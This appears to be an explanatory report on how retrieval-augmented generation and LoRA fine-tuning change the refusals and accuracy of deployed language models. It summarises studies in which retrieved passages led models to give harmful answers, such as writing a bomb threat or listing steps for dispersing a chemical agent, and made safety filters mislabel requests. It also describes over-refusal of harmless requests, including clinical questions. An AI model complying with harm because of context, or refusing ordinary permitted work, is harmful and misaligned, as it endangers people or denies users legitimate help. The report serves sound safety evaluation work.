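# How retrieval-augmented generation and LoRA fine-tuning change the safety of a deployed language model

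## What institutions add to a language model, and what "safety" means here

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Hospitals, banks, law firms and public bodies seldom use a model exactly as its developer released it. Many use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages in the institution's own documents that match a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Others use examples of their own past work to train a small add-on to the weights, often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Some do both. The developer ran its safety tests on the model it released, so an institution that relies on those tests needs to know whether the results still apply to the system its staff use.

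### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages, and the model learns to refuse requests in the later ones. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute published the model at every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage in which the model learns to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, scientific papers and other material. The resulting pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions of the same kind.

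Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that can hold a conversation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. In preference training, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well. These stages use far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for the supervised stage and 150,000 pairs for the preference stage. Even so, post-training can have a large effect. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, recall that human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

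Developers teach refusal the same way, by adding examples of harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals often need to make up only about 5% of the data for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful requests, a rule of thumb that goes back to experiments from 2023.

Testers measure a model's safety with a benchmark, a fixed list of requests, most or all of them harmful. They collect the model's answers, and a judge, usually a second language model, labels each one safe or unsafe. The score is the share of unsafe answers.

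In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran two such benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, on successive stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests and the finished chat model to 3.9%. On AILuminate the share fell from 35.4% to 9.8%. The judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, so some of the pretrained model's safe answers may have been useless rambling rather than refusals. The unsafe rates were lower after supervised fine-tuning alone, at 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 4.8% on AILuminate, than in the finished model. Preference training then raised them, and reinforcement learning did not bring them back down to that level, so further training can weaken refusals even when the model's own developer does it.

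A language model refuses when a refusal is the most likely continuation of the input. No rule inside the model checks each request against a list, so the boundary between what it refuses and what it answers is not sharp. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes giving the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical information. The model refused the one that sounded malicious and fully answered the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a general, harmless reply to a risky question can score as high as a well-explained refusal. A model trained this way may refuse less often without being less safe.

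Whether a model refuses a harmful request also depends partly on chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got responses with different labels (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) across the runs. Some of those differences came from the judge that labeled the responses, not from the model. All four models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to today's largest models.

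### Two meanings of "base model"

Work on adaptation often compares a model with its "base model", a term used in two ways. Ettinger and colleagues and Latif and colleagues use it for the pretrained model, before any chat or safety training. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), defines base models as "the models before customization by the user", which includes finished, safety-trained chat models. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* also uses the term this way, for chat models before they are fine-tuned on messages from a booking service.

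Confusing the two for Olmo 3 7B would mean mistaking 39.0% for 3.9%. The claim that an adapted model is "as safe as its base" is reassuring if "base" means the chat model, but it gives almost no reassurance if "base" means the pretrained model. Here, *original model* therefore always means the safety-trained chat model before an institution adapts it. *Pretrained model* keeps its narrow sense, and an *adapted model* is the original model after fine-tuning has changed its weights.

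### Why institutions adapt a model

The most obvious reason is that the original model was not trained on the documents it needs. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) describe a staff assistant they built at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. It uses Kimi K2.6, a model of about a trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download. They tested it on 180 questions about fee schedules, clinical guidelines and hospital manuals. Without documents, the model got 10.7% right, and nearly all of those were questions whose correct answer was that the information was unavailable. With the ten best passages from a single search added to its input, it got 81.3% right, and with tools to search the collection itself, it got 97.2%. The development team wrote the questions, so these percentages may not apply to hospital work in general,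 but the 70-point gain from adding passages leaves little doubt that the documents helped on this test.

Documents also change, and *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) points out that an institution can keep adding to a document store, whereas fine-tuning captures knowledge only as it stood at the time of training. In health care, the stores hold clinical guidelines, institutional protocols and patient records. The main motive for using them is to reduce false or unsupported statements, according to *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a review of the field.

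Confidentiality often determines where the model runs. Hokkaido's patient data stay inside a closed network that rules out cloud services, so the model must also run there, as it has since 14 September 2026. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency with the same constraint. Its Romanian-language assistant searches internal rules and 15,073 resolved support tickets that cannot leave the premises.

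On paper, running a model on-premises is also cheaper. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed*, estimate that a mid-sized hospital with 648,000 requests a day would pay about $900,000 a year for a cloud service at GPT-4o's prices, compared with a one-time payment of $150,000 for a server. The estimate leaves out electricity and staff, and it compares a large commercial model with one that fits on four graphics processors. Hokkaido's machine has eight newer processors and holds a trillion-parameter model, so on-premises models no longer have to be small.

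Institutions usually fine-tune a model's weights to teach it their house style. A hospital, for example, has its own way of answering that a general chat model does not know. Fine-tuning is no longer limited to specialists. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning for a particular domain or task as routine for ordinary users.

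### Changing the context and changing the weights

A hospital might use an assistant with both additions. Nurses and doctors ask it about procedures, and it answers from the hospital's internal guidelines. It also has an adapter, the small set of trained weights that LoRA produces, which the hospital made from replies its staff had written. When a nurse asks what to do after a needlestick injury, the system searches the *corpus*, the collection of guidelines, for relevant passages. It combines these with its standing instructions and the nurse's question to form the *context*, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The model, with the adapter attached, then writes its reply in the hospital's style.

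Retrieval changes what the model reads but not its weights, so the hospital still runs the weights the developer tested, though on inputs the developer never saw. If the hospital deletes a guideline, later searches cannot retrieve it. LoRA adds a correction, called an adapter, to the weights. The adapter affects every answer, including answers to questions unlike anything in the past replies used to train it. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but while it is in place, the hospital is using a model the developer did not test.

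*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used the same data for retrieval and LoRA fine-tuning. The data were 144,000 patient messages from an American hospital, with the replies clinicians sent, and three models of about 8 billion parameters drafted such replies. Clinicians included a medical assessment in 34% of their replies, while the unmodified models included one in 89% of their drafts. That share fell to 79% with the five most similar past exchanges in the context, and to 23% with a LoRA adapter trained on all 144,000. Treatment plans appeared in 19% of clinicians' replies and 82% of the unmodified models' drafts, falling to 65% with retrieval and 26% with the adapter. The comparison is uneven because five examples are far fewer than 144,000, and the hospital does not allow these models on live messages. Still, the results fit the view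 in *Responsible AI in Business* that retrieval affects a model's learned behaviour less than fine-tuning does.

None of this makes retrieval harmless to refusals. A passage in the context can tip a decision to refuse although no weight has moved.

The additions can also depend on each other. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a compliance assistant whose LoRA-type training consists of reading retrieved passages. Some training examples mix the right passage with irrelevant ones and others leave it out, so that the model learns to use evidence when it is there and not to invent it when it is missing. Testing that adapter without documents would not measure what it was trained to do. Zhang and colleagues describe a hospital server on which four services, from patient triage to record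 writing, share one frozen model and add their own adapters, making several adapted models from one original. A safety evaluation therefore often needs to examine the *deployed system*, which is everything that shapes an answer in use: the model, the adapter, the instructions, the retrieved documents and any filters.

### Terms for what can go wrong

"Safety" here covers both whether the assistant helps with things it should not and whether what it tells the staff is true. Adaptation can change one without changing the other. The table gives the terms, with the hospital assistant as the example.

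| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining a request because fulfilling it would do harm | A user asks how to take opioids from the ward's stock unnoticed, and the assistant declines |
| Harmful compliance | The share of harmful requests that the model fulfils; many papers call it attack success rate | The assistant gives real help with 4 of 100 such requests: 4% |
| Over-refusal | Declining a harmless request | A nurse asks for the maximum dose of morphine, and the assistant declines because morphine is an opioid |
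| Abstention | Answering that the information is unknown or not in the documents | No guideline covers a new drug, and the assistant tells the nurse so |
| Factual accuracy | Whether an answer is true | The assistant gives the correct deadline for reporting a needlestick injury |
| Faithfulness | Whether the documents the model received support its answer | The assistant repeats the deadline in the passage it received, which may be out of date |
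| Safety profile | How a model's failures spread over kinds of harm, together with its over-refusals and false answers | The assistant refuses all requests about theft, fulfils some about falsifying records, and gets one dose in fifty wrong |

Over-refusal can look absurd. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that a model called SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, calling the request inappropriate, and refused to design a diaper advertisement because it would not assist with children's products.

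Abstention is hard to score. In the Hokkaido test, the model without documents correctly answered every question whose source was missing from the collection, but only because it kept answering that the information was unavailable. Those answers also made it useless for nearly all the other questions.

When the corpus is wrong, an answer can be faithful to it and still be inaccurate. Guruprakash and Krithika note that if the search brings up the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. Enda and colleagues found that one reference answer in their own answer key agreed with the hospital's collection but reproduced an error from the conversion of the original file. The automatic grader would have marked an assistant correct for repeating that error.

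A single rate of harmful compliance doesn't show how a model's behavior varies by type of request. In Larsen's tests, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers to a request shared a label. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable, and a hospital would care much more about those requests than about the copyright ones.

None of these terms covers the omission of contingency advice, such as telling a patient to call the triage line if dizziness sets in. Seegmiller and colleagues found such advice in 22% of clinicians' replies and 18% of the unadapted models' drafts, but in only 2% of drafts written with the LoRA adapter. They counted it with an automatic classifier that is only moderately reliable on this category, but the drop is large. Neither a refusal benchmark nor a check of the draft's statements would detect the omission, because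 a draft without the advice is not a refusal and need not contain a false statement.

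## How retrieved documents change what a model refuses

A model refuses only when a refusal is the most likely continuation of its input, so retrieved text can make it answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or the reverse. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly with Wikipedia or web pages as the corpus and fixed lists of harmful requests as the test. These conditions are simpler than those in a hospital or a bank.

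### The pipeline, step by step

The institution first splits its documents into passages, often called chunks, because whole documents take up too much of the model's input. For *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) split English Wikipedia at paragraph breaks and joined short paragraphs until each passage had at least 1,000 characters, which gave them 20,464,398 passages. Splitting can separate a procedure from its warning, but retrieval still weakens refusals. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). When they gave models only the parts of a web page that best matched the request, the average score was 0.88 points higher than with no page at all. A summary of the page raised it by 0.58 points.

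The system then builds an index so that it can find passages quickly. A sparse index records which words each passage contains. BM25, the standard sparse method, ranks passages higher when they contain more of the question's words, and it gives rare words more weight. A dense index stores each passage as a list of numbers, computed by a neural network so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Dense search can therefore match "needlestick" to a guideline that only mentions "sharps injuries".

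Neither sparse nor dense search checks whether a request is acceptable, so a harmful question retrieves passages on a harmful subject. Most of the evidence comes from sparse search, but *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) also reports a test of dense search with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The model refused 97% of the harmful prompts in the XSTest list without retrieval and 68% with dense search.

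From the ranking, the system keeps the top *k* passages. An and colleagues kept five, and Hokkaido's hospital assistant keeps ten. A template then joins these passages to an instruction and the user's question, and the model answers the combined text. An and colleagues write this as

r = G(i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q)

where *q* is the question, *Dₖ* the top *k* passages, *i* the instruction, ⊕ the template, *G* the model and *r* its response. Without retrieval the formula is r = G(i′ ⊕ q). The instruction changes too, from *i′* to *i*: one tells the model to use only its own knowledge, the other to use only the documents. A comparison of the two settings therefore measures the passages and the new instruction together. An and colleagues also tried an instruction that allowed both sources, and the share of unsafe answers hardly changed.

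How the text reaches the model matters somewhat more. Nawal and colleagues tested eight open models, which averaged 1.80 on the harm scale with no page and 2.47 with the page in the prompt, as in ordinary RAG. The average was 2.66 when the models received the harmful request first and then fetched the page with a tool, and 2.44 when they fetched the page in an earlier turn, before seeing the request. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already acted on.

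Many systems also have a filter, a separate model that labels questions or answers as safe or unsafe. If the filter also reads the retrieved passages, they can change the label it gives. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on more than 6,000 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the label on 10.9% of the questions on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct label into a wrong one. When the filters checked answers instead of questions, 8.4% of the labels changed. Attaching only one passage produced most of the effect.

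### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of refusals with and without retrieval. They collected 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets and sorted them into 16 risk categories, such as malware, fraud and political campaigning. Eleven models answered each question without documents and then with the five best Wikipedia passages. The corpus contained no planted text, and the questions weren't worded to trick the models. A filter model, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe based only on the question and the answer. It agreed with another judge on 85% of the answers it was checked on, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

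Eight of the eleven models gave clearly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% (about 17 questions) to 9.2% (more than 500). Its unsafe answers spread from seven categories, most often legal advice, malware and personal financial advice, to all 16. All eleven models received the same passages, but the categories in which unsafe answers increased differed between models, so the passages alone cannot explain the increase.

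An and colleagues tested whether the models had copied harmful answers from Wikipedia. They had two models check each set of five passages, and counted a set as unsafe if at least one passage contained a harmful answer to the question. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, most of them about well-known malware. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in each case.

| Model | No documents | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
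|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
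| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

An unsafe passage makes an unsafe answer much more likely, but unsafe passages are rare. For Llama-3-8B, the two cases combine as follows:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.48% + 1.67% ≈ 9.2%

Safe passages thus account for 7.48 of the 9.15 percentage points, or about 82% of the model's unsafe answers. If the hospital removed every passage that contained a harmful answer, most of the model's unsafe answers would remain.

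This result depends on how accurate the label "safe" is. A passage counted as unsafe only if both checking models agreed, so they may have missed some unsafe passages. If missed passages caused every extra unsafe answer from Llama-3-8B, and were as dangerous as the ones the models caught, about 24% of the sets labelled safe would have to contain one. An and colleagues also reviewed a sample by hand, and an error that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still lower the 82%.

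Three models did not fit the pattern. Zephyr, which its developers had tuned with little regard for refusals, was already so unsafe that retrieval made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe responses stayed near 1% overall. Gemma-7B appeared to become slightly safer, but a model that reads documents badly will look safe on a test like this, and Gemma-7B also declined 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, typically because it failed to find them.

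Some of the 16 categories also fit institutions poorly. An and colleagues point out that answering a legal question from a corpus of statutes may not count as unauthorised legal practice. A law firm would want its assistant to answer such questions, so it would have to exclude them before applying the percentages to its own system.

### How harmless passages lead to harmful answers

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers the model had produced from safe passages and found two patterns. In one, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, one passage described how police attach GPS trackers to fleeing cars, and the model turned it into advice on using GPS to escape. Another explained why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and the model used it to write a speech promoting denial.

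In other cases, the model added harmful content that was not in the passages, drawing on what it had learned in training despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training covers questions asked without documents far better than requests to summarise sources. A relevant passage may make the request look like an ordinary reading task, and once the model starts to answer, it draws on everything it learned in training. They did not look inside the models to test this.

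Nawal and colleagues provide better evidence for the second pattern. They collected 1,405 real web pages on the subjects of 320 harmful requests and rated each page from 1 (argues against the act) to 5 (helps with it). Helpful pages raised the average harm score from 1.80 to 2.91. Pages that argued against the act still raised it to 2.25, and seven of the eight models scored higher with such a page than with none. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed one when given a page for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and incident reporting.

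The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page. When Nawal and colleagues masked the subject-specific words but kept the page's disapproving tone, the models refused again. This result fits the idea that the subject matter brings out what the model already knows, and it is hard to explain as copying.

### When the answer is missing from the documents

Ordinary retrieval tests don't control whether the search finds the harmful answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026) removed the search step and used hand-picked documents instead. It used a language model to write harmful questions that a particular Wikipedia article could answer, and tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 of them. Each model received every question under four conditions: with no documents, with an article that contained the answer, with articles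 on the same topic that did not contain it, and with random articles on subjects such as gardening.

They measured harm and accuracy separately. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three filters flagged it, and 17.4% of answers across all models and conditions met that threshold. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the article contained the answer, and the fewest with random articles. With articles on the same topic, the rate of harmful answers from Gemma, Llama and Ministral fell to about what it was without documents, or below it. Phi's rate stayed slightly above its low rate without documents, and Qwen's stayed well above its own.

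The accuracy figures help explain this. They are the share of harmful questions the model answered correctly, so a safe model would score low.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
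| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

When the article contained the answer, every model revealed far more than it did without the article. Harm rates rose most for technical subjects such as explosives, chemical weapons, drugs and cyberattacks. For Ministral and Qwen they also rose on suicide and self-harm, which would be a greater concern for a hospital. The filters passed some accurate answers as harmless, including some that described historical events and some that presented the same details as "educational".

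When the articles covered the topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral answered fewer questions correctly than they had without documents. They mostly followed the instruction to use only the documents. Phi and Qwen, the two models whose harm rates stayed above their starting level, answered slightly more questions correctly, about eight more for Phi and five more for Qwen. These small gains suggest that both models kept answering from memory.

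For example, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given articles on the topic, it noted that they did not contain the details, then listed steps of its own. When given random articles, it noted that the information was missing and stopped. Indira Saravanan and Fraser suspect that Qwen's training explains the difference, but have not tested that.

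### Safe documents, unsafe answers

An and colleagues found that harmless passages made most models less safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found this clearly in only one model out of five. The difference is probably due partly to the kinds of questions they used. An and colleagues included writing tasks, such as a guide to escaping the police or a misleading speech, which a model can write from almost any material on the subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content, along with legal and medical advice. They asked for specific facts, and a model can easily decline to answer when the three articles it reads don't contain the fact.

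The choice of model also matters. Nawal and colleagues tested three of the same models with pages that argued against the harmful act. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 1.97 to 2.90 on their scale, while Gemma-3-12B barely moved, from 2.02 to 1.97, and Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 1.76 to 1.93. Llama's score may be too low, because about half of its outputs in that test contained only a call to the fetching tool. Still, two research groups with different questions and different documents both found Qwen to be the vulnerable model.

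Harmless documents can therefore lead to harmful answers, as several groups have found. The rate varies so much with the model and the kind of request that the 82% for Llama-3-8B is not a reliable estimate for other systems. Documents that contain the harmful answer increase harm more consistently, and did so in every model that either study tested.

The length of the added text seems to matter much less than its subject. An and colleagues found that one passage could change a model's behaviour and that more passages tended to make the behaviour worse. But the extra passages were also relevant to the question, so length and relevance increased together. The models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were safer with random articles than with no documents. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, pages on unrelated subjects slightly lowered the average harm score, from 1.80 with no page to 1.72.

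The random articles were not always as long as the others. In the one complete record that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print, the random articles total about 8,300 characters and the articles on the same topic about 33,900. But the article with the answer has only about 9,200 characters, and that condition produced the most harm in every model. A few pages of text therefore do not seem to weaken refusals by their length alone. These experiments do not show what happens with inputs of hundreds of pages.

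### Refusing, and not finding the answer

Institutions should not rely on the kind of safety that the random articles produced. Without documents, Phi refused to answer a question about causing fatal car accidents on the grounds that helping would be wrong, and suggested where to seek support. Given articles about gardening, it replied that the documents did not mention the subject. The first reply is a safety refusal and the second is an abstention, but a test that counts only harmful answers scores them the same.

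A model that abstains because it lacks information can start answering once a retrieved document supplies it. Gemma answered 2.0% of the harmful questions correctly when given random articles and 74.9% when an article contained the answer. A hospital that tested its assistant before loading its toxicology guidelines could see almost no harmful answers, then many after loading them.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser used another language model to classify the refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with articles on the same topic, and even more common with random articles. The model's labels matched those of human readers on about 85% of a sample. Most of the mismatches were over replies that opened with an apology for missing information and then answered anyway. These replies are neither abstentions nor refusals, so a judge that relies mainly on the opening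 sentence will misclassify them.

### Models that search for themselves

In the simplest systems, the user's question is the search query. A search agent is a model that decides whether to search and what to search for, often several times before it answers. In their NeurIPS paper *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu and colleagues tested four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each with and without this ability.

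All five models refused less often as agents with retrieval. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of the harmful prompts in XSTest without retrieval, 85% with access to Wikipedia, and 85% to 89% with access to the web, depending on the software. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 fell from 96% to 68% with Wikipedia and to 55% with one of the web agents. For most models, the largest drop came from adding Wikipedia, and switching to the open web made little further difference. With Llama, a single retrieved document caused most of the change. Retrieving ten documents at each of four search steps lowered refusals only slightly further, and better search results did not make the model less safe.

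Refusals sometimes fell without a proportionate increase in harm. When Llama retrieved documents from Wikipedia, its refusal rate on XSTest fell from 98% to 86%, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many of the answers that replaced refusals must have been fairly harmless.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that these agents often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without retrieval, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. In the main tests, the refusal rates support this only for questions about stereotypes. On both lists of harmful requests, the agents refused more often than the uncensored version of the same model. With dense search, however, Llama refused less often than its uncensored version on both lists (68% against 78% on XSTest, and 36% against 54% on SafeArena, a list of harmful tasks for web agents).

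Larger models' scores fell less. When Gemma 3 could search Wikipedia, the 1-billion-parameter version's score on XSTest fell from 99% to 68%, while the 27-billion-parameter version's fell from 100% to 94%. On SafeArena, even the largest Gemma's score fell from 91% to 70%.

Letting a model choose whether to search can also lead to fewer harmful answers than always giving it retrieved passages. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 919 harmful prompts. The model gave harmful answers to 16.2% of them without retrieval, 44.3% when the system always added passages, and 29.1% when it acted as an agent that chose whether to search. The choice did not help an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose rates were 5.9%, 9.9% and 12.7% respectively.

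On two of their three lists, answers were least harmful when the agent did not search and most harmful when it wrote a harmful query. The query may not have caused the harm, because a model already likely to help with a harmful request would also write such queries. Removing unsafe documents from the search results barely reduced harm. For a version of the Qwen agent that Zhan and colleagues had trained to answer questions better, the harmful share fell only from 32.4% to 31.7%. This agrees with An and colleagues' finding that most unsafe answers come from safe passages.

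### Newer and larger models

Most of the models in these tests are small, and many date from 2023 or 2024. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the test questions would break the providers' terms of service. The most recent comparison to include several commercial models, by Nawal and colleagues in May 2026, still covers only GPT-4, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and a Claude Sonnet model.

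A page that argued against the harmful act raised the harm scores of all six commercial models. The increase was only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with an average of 0.45 for open models. But it was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not all commercial models are resistant. Without a retrieved page, Claude Sonnet scored 1.00, the lowest possible score, which means it refused every request.

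These results give some reason to expect smaller effects in well-trained recent models. But none of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, and they vary too much to predict how a newer model would behave. An institution that uses a newer model would have to test it with its own documents.

### When documents make a model refuse too much

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Harmful passages can enter a corpus by accident or through tampering. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RagRefuse, a benchmark that tests how such passages affect a model's responses to harmless questions. In one example, a user asks for the clinical steps in evaluating chest pain, and the context contains ordinary passages on triage and heart tests, along with one about a fake medical certificate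 for euthanasia.

Each of the benchmark's 2,970 examples combines a question with three, five or seven passages, which may be all harmless, all harmful or a mix of both. The examples cover medicine, chemistry, law, finance, cybersecurity and a mixed group. On the test set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

For Llama, the harmful passages caused most of these refusals. Contexts with only harmless passages had little effect, but one harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled the refusal rate, and longer contexts with more harmful text raised it further. The effect was largest for questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law, and hospital pharmacy staff ask about both chemistry and medicine.

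The 53.4% average includes contexts made up entirely of harmful text, which a curated corpus would seldom produce. Maskey and colleagues also took their harmful passages from collections of answers to harmful requests, such as instructions for building a bomb. A hospital's overdose protocols or a bank's fraud manual cover some of the same subjects for legitimate reasons, but RagRefuse contains no such documents.

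## How retrieval changes accuracy and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Retrieval weakens refusals in many models, but institutions adopt it because it makes answers more accurate. Without documents, a model answers from what it learned in training, and it learns little about facts that rarely appear in the training data. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a model when a court decided a case. If the case is obscure, the model may give a plausible but wrong year. With retrieval, it only has to read the year from a document.

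Models answer far more accurately from a document they are given than from what they learned in training, though they still make mistakes. Providing documents also changes how often a model answers "I don't know".

### What the right passage adds

Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave their five open models 1,000 harmless questions in addition to the harmful ones. The table shows the share each model answered correctly. For the last column, the context mixed text containing the answer with distractors, which are passages without it.

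| Model | No documents | Answer present | Answer and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 20.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 28.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 24.1% |

Both the gain and the loss are probably larger here than on ordinary questions. The questions come from *MIRAGE* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025), which includes only questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with passages but not without them. This selection lowers scores without passages and raises scores with them. GPT-4o, which played no part in the selection, answered 45.8% of the questions correctly without documents and 91.1% with the right passage, a gain of 45 points, compared with about 80 for the models in the table.

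The loss from distractors is harder to explain. When Park and colleagues mixed one relevant passage with four irrelevant ones, their models still scored 74% to 87%, only 4 to 9 points below their scores with the relevant passage alone. Qwen2-7B scored 83.7%, while its successor Qwen-2.5-7B scored 24.1% in the table above. A newer model is unlikely to be 60 points worse at the same task, so the two tests must differ in some other way. Indira Saravanan and Fraser limited how much answer-bearing text their mixed condition included, which may have removed text the models needed. For simple questions that one passage can answer, 4 to 9 points is the better estimate of how much distractors lower accuracy.

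### Five ways an answer can still be false

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant for the deadline for reporting a needlestick injury. The answer can be false for any of these reasons:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The search does not find the right passage | It returns the guideline on disposing of needles, not the one on reporting injuries |
| The passage is wrong or outdated | The corpus still holds last year's guideline, with the old deadline |
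| The model ignores the passage | The passage gives the hospital's deadline, but the model gives one it learned in training |
| The model misreads the passage | The passage gives one deadline for staff and another for students, and the model swaps them |
| The model fills a gap from memory | The passages give no deadline, and the model supplies one |

A search that finds nothing useful causes harm if the model then makes up an answer, but little if the model says it doesn't know.

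How often the search fails depends heavily on the search method. Park and colleagues compared eleven dense search models. The best put 96% of the relevant passages in its top five results, and the worst put 71% there. Of the questions GPT-4o could answer when given the right passage directly, it missed 10.6% with the best search model and 22.7% with the worst.

Better search cannot fix the errors that remain when a model already has the right passage. With only that passage in its context, GPT-4o still got 8.9% of the questions wrong, and the much older Llama-2-7B got 17.0% wrong. In one example, the passage included both the original name of Torquay, Australia, which was Spring Creek, and a later directory listing, Puebla. The model gave the correct original name without the passage but answered "Puebla" with it. Documents turned a correct answer into a wrong one in fewer than 1% of cases,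 but the models could already answer few of the selected questions without them.

MIRAGE cannot measure the effect of outdated documents, because it treats the relevant passage as correct.

### Answering from memory when told not to

An and colleagues tested how often models answer from memory when the passages they are given don't contain the answer. They chose 445 harmless questions whose answers appeared in five retrieved Wikipedia passages and told eleven models to use only the passages. Then they replaced the passages with five random ones. A model that followed the instruction would now answer almost none of the questions correctly.

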